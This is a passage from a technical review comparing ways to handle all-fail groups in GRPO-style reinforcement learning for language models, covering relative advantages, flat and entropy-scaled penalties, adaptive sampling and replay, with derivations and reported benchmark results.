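Here $q(c)$ is the probability that the model gives that token after the thought, and $q_0$ is the probability from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without thinking. If the copy gives the right token a probability of 0.40 and the model gives it 0.30 after thinking, the reward is $\log 0.75=-0.29$. A negative reward means thinking made the prediction worse, so zero is a natural acceptability bar.

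For each piece of text, the trainer samples $G$ thoughts and computes

$$A_i=\frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i-\bar r),$$

with no division by the standard deviation. If every thought in the group did harm, the least harmful one still gets a positive advantage.

### Why the relative update is right on average

Let $\mu$ be the policy's expected reward. Given thought $i$, each of the other $G-1$ rewards has an expected value of $\mu$, so the group mean has an expected value of $\frac1G r_i+\frac{G-1}{G}\mu$. Subtracting that from $r_i$ leaves $\frac{G-1}{G}(r_i-\mu)$, and the factor in front of the advantage cancels the fraction:

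$$\mathbb{E}[A_i\mid c_i]=r_i-\mu.$$

The expected update is therefore $\mathbb{E}[(r-\mu)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta]$. The $\mu$ term averages to zero, as it does for any baseline that doesn't depend on the answer, which leaves the policy gradient $\nabla_\theta J$. The sign of the rewards doesn't affect the update, since adding 10 to every reward would make them all positive and leave every advantage unchanged.

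Hatamizadeh and colleagues then ask how fast the expected reward rises. They model learning with the replicator equation, which Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, also use for GRPO and compare to natural selection. Each thought's probability grows or shrinks in proportion to how far its reward is from the average:

$$\dot\pi(c)=\pi(c)\,[r(c)-\mu].$$

If the rewards stay fixed, the expected reward changes at the rate

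$$\frac{dJ}{d\tau}=\sum_c\dot\pi(c)\,r(c)=\sum_c\pi(c)\,[r(c)-\mu]^2=\operatorname{Var}_\pi[r(c)]\ \ge 0,$$

where $\tau$ is training time. So the expected reward never falls, and it rises fastest when the thoughts differ most. The equation describes an idealized learner that adjusts each probability directly. For an ordinary small gradient step, the expected gain is roughly the step size times the squared length of the gradient, which can't be negative either.

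### Four harmful thoughts

Hatamizadeh and colleagues illustrate this with four equally likely thoughts, all harmful. The update multiplies each thought's probability by $e^{0.5A_i}$ and rescales the results to sum to one.

| Thought | Reward | Advantage | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.80 | −0.333 | 0.250 | 0.210 |
| 2 | −0.60 | −0.067 | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| 3 | −0.50 | +0.067 | 0.250 | 0.257 |
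| 4 | −0.30 | +0.333 | 0.250 | 0.293 |

The expected reward rises from −0.5500 to −0.5284, a gain of 0.0216. The variance formula predicts a gain of 0.0217, which is the variance of the rewards (0.0325) multiplied by the step size of 0.5 and the factor of 4/3.

After two more steps in the example, the fourth thought has become helpful, with a reward of +0.05, and the expected reward has reached −0.2244. Before each new step, however, Hatamizadeh and colleagues assume that the rewards of the third and fourth thoughts have improved. Of the total rise of 0.326 in expected reward, the three updates account for 0.134 and the assumed improvements for 0.191.

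With the original rewards held fixed, three updates bring the expected reward only to −0.487. After twenty updates it is −0.318, with 92% of the probability on the fourth thought. It cannot exceed −0.30, the reward of the best available thought. As probability concentrates on that thought, the variance goes to zero and learning stops.

The assumption has some basis in RLP, where the same network writes the thought and predicts the token, so training it to write better thoughts may also help it use them. The proof doesn't establish this, because it treats the rewards as constants, as does the training code. Apart from scoring error, a verifier or judge in ordinary training gives a text the same score no matter how much the policy has learned, so the policy can pass the ceiling only by writing something new.

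RLP raised the average score of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and science tests to 36.0%, compared with 30.9% for ordinary pretraining on the same amount of text. That result covers helpful and harmful thoughts together, so it doesn't show how much the model learned from groups in which every thought was harmful. The proof also doesn't cover two steps used in the actual training, which are clipping the updates and dividing each thought's loss by its length.

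### Noise that averages out

The case for a gate rests on scoring error, which can decide the ranking when answers are nearly equal. Defenders of the relative update have a good reply, as long as the trainer doesn't normalize. Suppose that a judge adds an error $\varepsilon_i$ to each reward, and that the error averages zero for every answer, whatever the answer contains. The advantage is a linear function of the rewards, so

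$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde A_i\mid c_1,\dots,c_G]=A_i,$$

where $\tilde A_i$ is the advantage computed from the noisy scores. The errors leave the average direction of the update unchanged and only add variance.

If a judge with a normally distributed error of 0.2 scored the four thoughts above, it would rank the third above the fourth 24% of the time. Averaged over many scorings, the fourth would still get +0.333 and the third +0.067. Over repeated updates, the consistent part of the push grows in proportion to the number of updates, while the random part grows only with the square root of that number. The near-tied group from the previous section had a signal-to-noise ratio of at most 0.85. Ten such groups would raise that ceiling to about 2.7 if the policy changed little between them.

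A similar result holds for right-or-wrong rewards. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, consider a verifier that accepts a wrong answer with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects a right one with probability $\rho^-$. The expected observed reward is

$$\rho^+ +(1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*,$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward. Subtracting a baseline removes the constant, so the errors shrink the expected advantage without changing its sign, as long as the two error rates add up to less than 1. With rates of 10% and 20%, 70% of the signal remains. Rad and colleagues tested this by corrupting the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python. Accuracy rose when the verifier was better than chance and fell when it was worse.

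In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad and colleagues conclude that noise slows learning but doesn't change where it ends. El Mansouri and colleagues find that noise also lowers the final accuracy. The results differ because the basic model in *Rate or Fate?* has no KL penalty. When there is a KL penalty, noise weakens the reward signal but not the pull towards the reference model.

This reply doesn't show that every noisy group is useful. When all the answers are equally wrong and the verifier accepts one by chance, each answer's expected advantage is zero, so on average the update neither harms nor improves the model. The reply also fails if the judge consistently overrates certain kinds of answer, because those errors don't cancel out.

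Normalization weakens the defence further. The trainer divides by the observed spread, which contains the same errors as the rewards, so the advantage is no longer linear in those errors and they no longer simply cancel. Even with exact rewards, division changes how much each prompt counts. If the four rewards above were ten times closer together, the variance formula would give a hundredth of the rate of improvement, but the normalized advantages would be as large as before. The combined update then no longer follows the gradient of the average reward across prompts, and it could lower that average if progress on one prompt makes the model worse at another. The proof therefore supports Dr. GRPO's way of computing advantages much better than plain GRPO's.

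A gate has a similar drawback, because the proof averages over every group the policy might produce. Dropping groups whose rewards are exactly tied removes nothing from the reward gradient, but requiring a minimum spread also discards groups with nonzero advantages. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that selecting groups this way generally biases the estimated advantages in the groups that remain. For example, with right-or-wrong rewards and a pass rate of 5%, groups of eight that contain both successes and failures have an average baseline of 0.149 instead of 0.05, so a success in such a group gets too little credit.

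### Partial progress and better-looking failure

A rising expected reward doesn't guarantee that acceptable answers become noticeably more common. Under the replicator equation, the pass rate $p$ changes at the rate

$$\dot p=p(1-p)(m_+-m_-),$$

where $m_+$ is the average reward of acceptable answers and $m_-$ that of unacceptable ones. Acceptable answers score higher by definition, so the pass rate can't fall. But when $p$ is 0.001, it rises at only about a thousandth of the gap between the two averages, and when $p$ is zero it doesn't move at all. Rad and colleagues describe this as a barrier, since reinforcement can't create an answer that starts with zero probability. Language models give almost any text some tiny probability, so in practice the barrier is that no group ever samples a good answer.

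A real model can do better than this equation suggests, because all of its answers depend on the same parameters, so reinforcing one answer also makes similar answers more likely. Learning from an all-fail group therefore helps if the acceptable answers resemble the least bad one more than they resemble the rest. The least bad answer's higher score reflects partial progress only if reinforcing that answer makes acceptable answers more likely.

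The reward scheme in *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives partial credit to programs that fail their tests. A program scores 0.2 if its syntax is valid, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it also prints anything at all. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests it passes. Every correct program in this setting has to run and print something, so the early credit teaches a real prerequisite to a model whose programs crash. But the scheme also gives 0.6 to a program that prints an irrelevant word and nothing to a nearly correct solution with one misplaced bracket.

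Scoring programs by the share of tests they pass seems safer. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 392 problems for which none of a model's 16 programs passed every test. One small GRPO update per problem barely changed the log-probability of a known correct solution. The same kind of update clearly raised it when a rewritten correct solution was added to the group.

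Li and colleagues attribute the weak result to updates that cancel each other out. In one group, the task was to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the others, modulo 12345. One program multiplied the whole grid into one huge number and then divided. It passed 84% of the tests before running out of time, and fixing it would take a different algorithm. Another program scored lower because of a small bug, although its approach was right. In 57% of the 392 groups, at least one program with the wrong approach got a positive advantage while a fixable one got a negative advantage. A judge model compared the programs with the correct solution and labeled any different core algorithm a wrong approach, so some of those programs may have been more promising than their label.

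The full training runs fit this finding. Partial credit sped up early learning for a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO but made little difference by the end, when 40.9% of single attempts were correct, compared with 40.6% under right-or-wrong rewards. With 16 attempts per problem, the model solved 55.6% of problems when trained on partial credit and 57.6% when trained on right-or-wrong rewards. A 4-billion-parameter model did worse with partial credit even on single attempts, at 44.2% compared with 46.4%.

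Part of the trouble may be that easy tests outnumber hard ones. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined the TACO collection of programming problems with an 8-billion-parameter model. They counted a test as easy if more than 80% of the model's programs passed it. On 53% of the problems, over nine-tenths of the tests were easy. If a problem has 18 easy tests and 2 hard ones, a program that passes only the easy tests scores 0.90, while one that passes both hard tests but fails four easy ones scores 0.80. They gave more weight to rarely passed tests and added a separate reward for passing all of them. Their method beat the alternatives they tested by up to 8.8 percentage points, though the gain reflects both changes together.

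The best evidence for learning from failures comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on puzzles in a programming language they had invented, so the model couldn't have seen it before. It solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Training with right-or-wrong rewards made no progress. Rewarding the share of tests passed improved the partial scores for about 100 steps, but then progress stalled, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. When they used partial credit as a warm-up and then switched to right-or-wrong rewards, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then jumped to nearly 100%. The warm-up had made complete solutions just common enough to be sampled and reinforced in the second stage.

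Li and colleagues tried the same kind of switch and got 40.6%, the same score as with right-or-wrong rewards alone. Their model could already solve many of its training problems, so most of them needed no warm-up. Partial credit can help most when the model starts with no successes, as it did on the puzzles in *RL Grokking Recipe*. It still failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the partial scores rose slightly and levelled off, and the model never produced a complete solution.

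## The case for penalising every failed answer

When every answer in a group fails, plain GRPO reinforces some of the failures if their rewards differ and provides no learning signal if they tie. Some researchers think both outcomes waste information. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, the model shouldn't repeat any of them, and the trainer can make them all less likely without a good answer for comparison.

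### A baseline that can't fall below the bar

Garg and colleagues enforce CoRPO's rule against rewarding failures through the baseline. They use the group mean $\bar r$, but don't let it drop below the acceptability bar $c$:

$$b=\max(c,\bar r),\qquad A_i=r_i-b.$$

If the group's mean reward is above the bar, this method is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. The trainer scores each answer against the mean, so even a good answer with a below-average reward is penalised. If the mean is below the bar, the trainer scores every answer against the bar instead.

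Garg and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, as it learned to judge pairs of solutions to coding or mathematics problems. Each pair has one right solution and one wrong one. The model rates each solution −2, −1, 1 or 2, and a fixed rule turns the gap between the ratings into a reward. The reward is 0.5 or 1 if the model rates the right solution higher and −1 or −2 otherwise, so the bar for an acceptable answer is 0.

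In one of the paper's examples, the model scored the right solution −1 and the wrong one 1, and this judgment earned a reward of −1. The group's mean reward was −1.125. GRPO uses that mean as its baseline, so it gives the wrong judgment an advantage of $-1-(-1.125)=+0.125$, while CoRPO gives it $-1-0=-1$. A group with seven rewards of −1 and one of −2 would have this mean, and GRPO would reinforce the seven wrong judgments because the eighth was worse. In one batch from early in a GRPO run, 18% of rollouts were failures with a positive advantage.

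CoRPO also changes the advantages in groups that contain a success. If one judgment earns 1 and seven earn −1, the mean reward is −0.75. GRPO without division by the standard deviation gives the success +1.75 and each failure −0.25. CoRPO gives them +1 and −1, so the success gets less credit and each failure gets four times the penalty.

Garg and colleagues see this caution as a benefit. The mean of eight rewards falls below the policy's true expected reward about half the time, and every advantage in the group is then too high. They argue that this makes a model commit too early to answers it already favours, and that advantages that are too low do less harm. They also cite earlier work in which only penalising wrong answers kept a model's answers diverse.

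### What the extra penalty adds

CoRPO's advantage is the relative one minus a penalty that is the same for the whole group:

$$A_i=(r_i-\bar r)-\max(0,\,c-\bar r).$$

On a prompt so hard that the group mean never reaches the bar, CoRPO's baseline is the constant $c$, which doesn't change the expected gradient. CoRPO's average update on those prompts therefore points in the same direction as the relative update that Hatamizadeh and colleagues defend, even though the relative update makes the least bad answer in a group more likely and CoRPO makes it less likely.

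Their example of four harmful thoughts shows why. With a bar of zero, all four advantages become negative, from −1.07 for the worst thought to −0.40 for the least harmful. Multiplying the probabilities by the same kind of factor as before and rescaling them to sum to one gives the same result as the relative update, with 29.3% on the least harmful thought, because there are no other thoughts to receive the probability.

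But those four thoughts were the only ones the model could produce, whereas a real group is a tiny sample of what a model could write. With a real group, the common penalty moves probability from the sampled answers to the rest, in proportions that depend on the model. The penalty doesn't indicate which of the other answers would be better.

The penalty also makes each update noisier. In the group with seven rewards of −1 and one of −2, the squared advantages sum to 0.875 if the trainer only subtracts the mean, and to 11 under CoRPO. Most of the extra push cancels out over many groups, but a single update contains all of it.

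### Better on new tasks, slightly worse on familiar ones

Garg and colleagues trained one pair of models on coding and another on mathematics, then tested each model on both subjects. In the table, pass@16 is the share of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts, and the mean is the average accuracy of a single attempt.

| Trained on | Tested on | Pass@16, GRPO | Pass@16, CoRPO | Mean, GRPO | Mean, CoRPO |
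|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 87.8 | 87.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 |
| Coding | Mathematics | 88.8 | 90.1 | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 89.3 | 88.4 | 63.0 | 61.5 |
| Mathematics | Coding | 83.4 | 83.9 | 47.0 | 47.2 |

CoRPO scores higher in every comparison on the unfamiliar subject and lower in every comparison on the familiar one. The pattern is suggestive, but the differences are small. The mathematics test has 157 items, so the gap between 88.8 and 90.1 is about two problems. Garg and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so readers can't tell how much these scores would vary by chance.

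The runs also didn't test exact ties. If all eight rollouts in a group earned −1, CoRPO's formula would give each of them −1, but Garg and colleagues dropped tied groups before training, as DAPO does.

### A flat penalty on tied groups

The simplest way to get an update from a tied group is to stop comparing its answers with each other. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, used the advantage

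$$A_i=2r_i-1,$$

which is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, whatever the rest of the group did. They call it the sign advantage.

It may seem that eight wrong answers can't point towards a right one. On average they do, a little. Let $p$ be the pass rate and $q=1-p$ the chance of a wrong answer. The average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over wrong answers is $\nabla\log q=-\nabla p/q$. An all-fail group turns up with probability $q^G$, so a penalty of −1 on each of its answers contributes

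$$-q^{G}\,\nabla\log q \;=\; q^{G-1}\,\nabla p$$

to the expected update. This raises the pass rate, and with it the chance that at least one of $G$ answers succeeds. The reason is simply that probability taken from wrong answers has to end up somewhere, and some of it ends up on right ones.

Penalising an all-fail group gives a weak signal when the pass rate is low. With a pass rate of 5% and groups of eight, a mixed group under GRPO pushes along $\nabla p$ with an average strength of 7.3, by Bay and Yearick's identity. An all-fail group with an advantage of −1 for every answer pushes with a strength of 1.05. The squared advantages add up to eight in both groups, so the noise is roughly the same, and the failed group carries about a seventh of the signal. At a pass rate of 1%, it carries about a thirty-third. At a pass rate of exactly zero, $\nabla p$ is also zero, so the penalty adds only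 noise for that prompt.

This suggests using a small penalty. If the gradients from different answers are independent and about equally long, weighting each group in proportion to its signal gives the best signal-to-noise ratio. At a pass rate of 5%, that means a penalty of about −0.14 instead of −1.

Nie and colleagues still got a very large gain from the full −1. They trained the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B for 200 steps on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and repeated the main comparison with seven random seeds. They call their baseline DrGRPO, but it divides by the standard deviation in mixed groups, so its advantages are essentially the same as plain GRPO's.

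| Method | Group size | Runs | Mean accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 25.5% | – |
| Group mean with division | 4 | 7 | 28.4% | 26.5–30.6% |
| Sign advantage | 4 | 7 | 73.8% | 64.6–90.1% |
| Group mean with division | 8 | 7 | 81.7% | 80.9–82.2% |
| Sign advantage | 8 | 5 | 85.8% | 82.6–93.6% |

With groups of four, the worst sign-advantage run beat the best baseline run by 34 points, which rules out luck. Nie and colleagues also tried a variant that gives each answer in an all-fail group only −1/4, and it reached 45.9%. This variant learned more than the baseline even though, by their calculation, its average push is smaller at a pass rate of 25%. They conclude that getting some signal from tied groups is what matters.

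However, the setting provided unusually little training signal. One logged baseline run contained 800 groups over 200 steps. In 55% of them every answer was wrong and in 14.5% every answer was right, which left about 246 mixed groups. If every prompt had a pass rate of 25%, only 32% of groups would have tied, but real prompts tend to be ones the model nearly always or nearly never solves. Doubling the group size reduced the gap from 45 points to 4.

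The sign advantage also gives every answer +1 when the whole group is correct, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of penalising failures. The model also seems to have gained little new ability, and to have mostly learned to find correct answers it could already produce. With sampled answers, training raised success on a single attempt by 11.9 points but success within 100 attempts by only 2.2.

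### Made-up rewards

*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes what looks like a different approach. Its method, AVSPO, adds virtual rewards that don't correspond to any answer to a tied group. The trainer includes these rewards when it calculates the group's mean and standard deviation, then computes advantages only for the real answers.

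AVSPO steps in when the share of tied groups in a batch, $a$, exceeds a threshold that starts at 0.5 and adapts during training. The number of virtual rewards is

$$K=\lceil G\sqrt{a}\,\rceil,$$

kept between 1 and $G$. In an all-wrong group, they run in equal steps from 0.1 down to $0.1/K$. In an all-right group, they lie between 0 and 1, below the real rewards.

Suppose five of the eight groups in a batch are tied, so $a=0.625$ and $K=7$. An all-wrong group of eight then has eight real rewards of 0 and seven virtual ones from 0.1 down to about 0.014. These fifteen rewards have a mean of 0.0267 and a standard deviation of 0.0345, so each wrong answer gets an advantage of −0.77.

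Every wrong answer gets the same −0.77. The virtual rewards create variance in the formula but add no information about which failure was worse, so AVSPO is in effect a flat penalty that grows with the share of ties. With groups of eight, the penalty ranges from −0.35 to −0.81. The value of 0.1 hardly matters, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it, as it cancelled the coefficient on Wang's prediction bonus.

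He and colleagues acknowledge that penalising all-fail groups biases the gradient, but argue that bias is better than no learning. The bias is limited for right-or-wrong rewards, because a flat penalty still pushes, on average, along $\nabla p$, the gradient of the probability of a correct answer. For a single prompt, the penalty therefore changes the size of the expected update but not its direction.

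*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* reports results from training six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 500 mathematics problems. The share of tied groups fell from 28–45% under GRPO to 11–18%, and average accuracy rose by roughly 4 to 6 points. An earlier version of the paper reports that the gains held across five seeds in the settings the team repeated.

Part of AVSPO's gain over GRPO, though, comes from doing less damage. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 89.2% on GSM8K before training, 71.8% after GRPO and 77.4% after AVSPO. Five of the six models scored lower on that test after AVSPO than before training. But AVSPO did more than limit losses on the harder MATH problems, where it improved all six models and beat GRPO on each.

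In the same table, the untrained Qwen2.5-3B scores 66.3% on GSM8K. Nie and colleagues measured 25.5% for a newer model three times its size. Their model was probably losing marks for something simple, such as the format or length of its answers, which is much easier to fix with training than weak arithmetic.

### Penalising some tokens more than others

A flat penalty treats every token in a wrong answer as equally to blame. Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, introduced a method called RL-ZVP that spreads the blame unevenly. It leaves mixed groups to GRPO. In an all-wrong group, token $t$ of answer $i$ gets the advantage

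$$A_{i,t}=-\alpha\Big(\max_k H_{i,k}-H_{i,t}\Big),$$

where $H_{i,t}$ is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution at that point, a measure of how undecided the model was, and $\alpha$ is 0.1 in the best runs. In an all-right group, each token gets $+\alpha H_{i,t}$.

If the highest entropy in a wrong answer is 4, a token to which the model gave all the probability (an entropy of 0) gets −0.4, and one with an entropy of 3 gets −0.1. The token with the highest entropy gets no penalty. Le and colleagues reason that high-entropy tokens are often where a line of reasoning branches, and that a branch that failed this time may still be worth trying again.

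RL-ZVP raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 31.1% to 33.9% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 49.9% to 55.1% for an 8-billion-parameter model. The larger model solved fewer than 5% of the problems in each batch at the start. Its accuracy dropped sharply in the first 200 updates under GRPO before recovering, but climbed steadily under RL-ZVP. A run that replaced tied groups with fresh ones reached only 49.6% on the larger model, despite using several times as many rollouts.

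Le and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time, using the small model and three of the benchmarks.

| Treatment of tied groups | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ignore them (GRPO) | 46.79% |
| Penalise all-wrong groups only | 47.25% |
| Reward all-right groups only | 47.75% |
| Both, with a flat −1 or +1 | 46.88% |
| Both, scaled by entropy | 49.90% |

The penalty added half a point on its own, but about two points when added to the reward for groups with only correct answers. If the two effects were simply additive, the penalty would add the same amount in both cases, so each may restrain the other. The flat version gained almost nothing, which contrasts sharply with the result of Nie and colleagues.

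The flat version probably also penalised most tokens much more heavily, so this comparison can't separate the benefit of entropy scaling from the benefit of a gentler penalty. The size of the penalty clearly matters. When Le and colleagues varied $\alpha$, accuracy was 46.8% at 0.05, 49.9% at 0.1, 48.2% at 0.2 and 45.8% at 0.3, which is worse than ignoring the tied groups. The method therefore needs tuning, and the right value may differ on other tasks.

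### Penalising confident mistakes

Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Waste Mistakes*, base the penalty on how likely the model was to give the wrong answer. They start from the idea that a policy is also a kind of classifier. If a question has $N$ right answers, one ideal policy gives each of them a probability of $D=1/N$ and gives every wrong answer zero. Dividing the policy's probability for an answer by $D$ then yields an implied probability that the answer is right:

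$$z=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{D(x)}.$$

Training this classifier on right-or-wrong labels, with the usual log-likelihood loss, leads to an update in which a right answer has a reward of 1 and a wrong one has a reward of

$$\tilde r=-\frac{z}{1-z}.$$

A wrong answer receives almost no penalty if the model gave it a low probability, and a large penalty if the model gave it a high one. Four wrong answers therefore no longer receive the same score unless the model gave them equal probabilities.

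If a question has one right answer and the model gave four wrong answers probabilities of 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01, their rewards become −0.25, −0.11, −0.05 and −0.01. Feng and colleagues then pass these rewards through GRPO's ordinary normalization, which gives advantages of −1.59, −0.06, +0.59 and +1.06.

So the method, called LENS, doesn't penalise every failure. It reinforces the wrong answers to which the model gave the lowest probability, which violates CoRPO's principle. That could help if unlikely answers tend to be closer to the truth on questions where the likely ones have failed. It could also reinforce nonsense, because garbled answers are unlikely too. Because of the division, even tiny differences in probability produce full-sized advantages. These differences aren't scoring noise, since the trainer has the exact probabilities, but they may not reflect quality.

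In Feng and colleagues' GRPO run on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with groups of 16, about 45% of groups contained only wrong answers early on, and 35% still did at the end. On the MATH benchmark, LENS beat GRPO with both that model and the smaller Qwen2.5-3B at every number of attempts tested, and the gains were concentrated on the two hardest levels. Reinforcing unlikely failures seems to have helped more than it hurt, at least on those problems.

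### A fixed baseline that made training worse

In January 2026, Niu, He and colleagues reported a result that counts against flat penalties in *From Absolute to Relative*. They replaced GRPO's group mean with a fixed baseline of 0.5, so a right answer scored +0.5 and a wrong one −0.5. Apart from a factor of two, this is the sign advantage. Accuracy fell significantly, including a decline late in training, and the share of answers cut off at the length limit became unstable. They saw the same pattern when they gave their own method, RLRR, a fixed baseline of 1, and concluded that absolute baselines are unsuitable for long runs.

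This doesn't refute CoRPO, whose baseline is fixed only while the group is doing badly. The table compares the rules using right-or-wrong rewards, groups of eight, a threshold of 0.5 and no division.

| Right answers in the group | Group mean: right / wrong | Fixed at 0.5: right / wrong | CoRPO: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – / 0 | – / −0.5 | – / −0.5 |
| 1 | +0.875 / −0.125 | +0.5 / −0.5 | +0.5 / −0.5 |
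| 6 | +0.25 / −0.75 | +0.5 / −0.5 | +0.25 / −0.75 |
| 8 | 0 / – | +0.5 / – | 0 / – |

CoRPO and the fixed baseline are identical until more than half of the answers are right. Beyond that point, CoRPO reinforces right answers less strongly, while the fixed baseline keeps reinforcing answers that the model already gets right every time. All-right groups become more common as a model improves, so this difference could explain why the damage appeared late. If so, the penalty on failures may not be the cause. But Niu and colleagues changed the treatment of all-right and all-wrong groups at the same time, and Garg and colleagues discarded tied groups, so neither experiment tests a penalty on all-wrong groups alone. The closest test is the RL-ZVP experiments, which found a half-point gain.

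This result is harder to reconcile with that of Nie and colleagues, who used nearly the same rule and saw a large gain. Their runs were short and had only a few groups per step, so almost any signal from tied groups helped despite its noise. Niu and colleagues trained in groups of eight, a size at which Nie and colleagues had found a much smaller benefit, and saw the problem grow over time. A flat penalty may speed up a run that gets little training signal and still destabilize a long one, though nobody has tested both in the same setup.

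RLRR is closer to CoRPO than its title suggests. Niu and colleagues reject the absolute baseline, but they too avoid rewarding wrong answers. RLRR ranks the answers in a group and adds a small bonus for a high rank, so the answers in an all-wrong group no longer tie. It also caps the advantage of any wrong answer at +0.001, so in an all-wrong group of eight with distinct ranks, training makes the four worst answers less likely and barely changes the probability of the four best.

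The ranking may not need to be good. On four mathematics benchmarks, GRPO averaged 36.3% and RLRR with a trained ranking model averaged 38.0%. When Niu and colleagues kept right answers above wrong ones but otherwise ranked at random, the average was still 37.5%. In an all-wrong group, random ranking pushes down half of the failures regardless of which are worse. Some of the gain may have come from mixed and all-right groups, where the random ranks also changed the advantages.

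## The case for finding an acceptable answer first

A trainer that skips a failed group, ranks its answers or penalises them all is using only the eight answers the policy wrote. Some researchers think it is a mistake to settle for those eight if the policy could write a good answer, alone or with some help. In their view, the trainer should get that answer first and only then update the model.

### How many samples a success takes

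The chance that a group of $G$ contains at least one success is one minus the chance that every rollout fails:

$$1-(1-p)^G.$$

| Pass rate | 8 rollouts | 64 rollouts | 256 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% | 23% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% | 92% |
| 5% | 34% | 96% | over 99.9% |

At a pass rate of 1%, all eight samples in a group fail 92% of the time, so one failed group is weak evidence that the problem is beyond the model. Even 64 failures don't prove that the model can't solve it. *Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) collected 595 mathematics problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed 64 times out of 64. When retested without further training, the same model solved 4.7% of them within 16 attempts.

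Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforce-Ada* that when every attempt in a group fails, the usual reason is that too few attempts were sampled. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 26.5% of a set of mathematics problems on a single attempt and 81.3% within 256 attempts, which supports their claim for most of the set. But if every problem had a pass rate of 26.5%, eight attempts would already have solved 91% of them, so pass rates must vary widely. The problems still unsolved after 256 attempts mostly have pass rates well below 1%, and sampling those until an attempt succeeds takes a lot of compute. A problem with pass rate $p$ needs $1/p$ attempts on average, or 1,000 at a pass rate of 0.1%.

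### Sampling until something works

Reinforce-Ada samples some prompts more than others. In its most successful version, the trainer samples each prompt in rounds until it has enough right answers and enough wrong ones, or reaches 32 answers. It then keeps four answers per prompt for the update, half of them right if possible, but computes the baseline from all the answers it sampled.

Suppose a prompt yields one right answer in 32. The baseline is 1/32, or about 0.03, so the right answer gets an advantage of +0.97 and each of the three wrong answers that the trainer keeps gets −0.03. An ordinary group of four would contain a right answer only about 12% of the time.

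This also changes the goal of training, and Xiong and colleagues intend it to. Sampling in proportion to $1/p$ amounts to maximising the average of $\log p$ instead of the average of $p$, because

$$\nabla\log p=\frac{\nabla p}{p}.$$

A prompt with a pass rate of 1% then counts fifty times as much as one with a pass rate of 50%.

On four mathematics benchmarks, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 45.3% after GRPO with groups of four, 47.3% with groups of sixteen and 47.6% with Reinforce-Ada. On three other models, Reinforce-Ada beat GRPO with groups of four by 1.1 to 1.3 points. All the runs lasted 600 updates, but a Reinforce-Ada update took 2.8 times as long as a GRPO update on the smallest model and 1.6 times as long on a 7-billion-parameter one, so part of the gain comes from extra compute.

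The experiment also left out most of the hardest prompts. Before training, Xiong and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt from the base model and discarded any prompt for which none of the answers was right. A prompt that the model answers correctly 1% of the time has about an 85% chance of being discarded this way. Their results show that extra sampling helps on moderately hard prompts, but not whether it helps on prompts the model almost always fails.

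### Reusing earlier successes

When a success takes a hundred rollouts to find, it is wasteful to train on it only once. Yoo and colleagues store individual rollouts and mix them into later batches, adding one old rollout for every two new ones. The trainer samples rollouts with larger advantages more often. In a group of eight, a lone success has an advantage seven times as large in magnitude as each failure's, and the trainer draws it about 2.6 times as often. The trainer deletes each rollout after ten steps because the policy has changed too much by then.

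With replay, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose by about 0.6 points for the two smaller models and 1.7 for the 4-billion-parameter model, whose results varied by one to two points between runs. How the trainer mixed old and new rollouts mattered at least as much. When it drew the whole batch from a single pool of both, the largest model did worse than under GRPO. Yoo and colleagues acknowledge that replay biases the gradient and that they don't correct for it. Because their trainer drops groups whose rollouts all earn the same reward, a prompt the model has never solved contributes nothing to replay.

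Sun and colleagues tried a version that can add correct answers directly to a group that has none. In the puzzle experiment where partial credit served as a warm-up, the trainer saved each correct program and added up to three of them to the group when the same puzzle came up again. Success jumped earlier, but the model then took longer to reach its final level. They suspect this delay occurred because the old programs no longer matched what the policy would write.

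### Learning from someone else's solution

When the policy has no success to replay, a person or another model can supply one. The trainer could raise the probability of that expert solution directly, but the mismatch is much worse than with replay.

The policy gradient is an average over the policy's own answers. If an answer comes from some other source $\mu$, the trainer has to reweight it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\,R\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

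The fraction is called the importance weight. If the policy's probability for each token of a 1,000-token solution is 1% lower than the expert's, the weight is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004, so the solution contributes almost nothing to the gradient. Occasionally a text gets an enormous weight, which makes the gradient very noisy. Capping the weights controls the noise, but then the update no longer follows the gradient of the expected reward.

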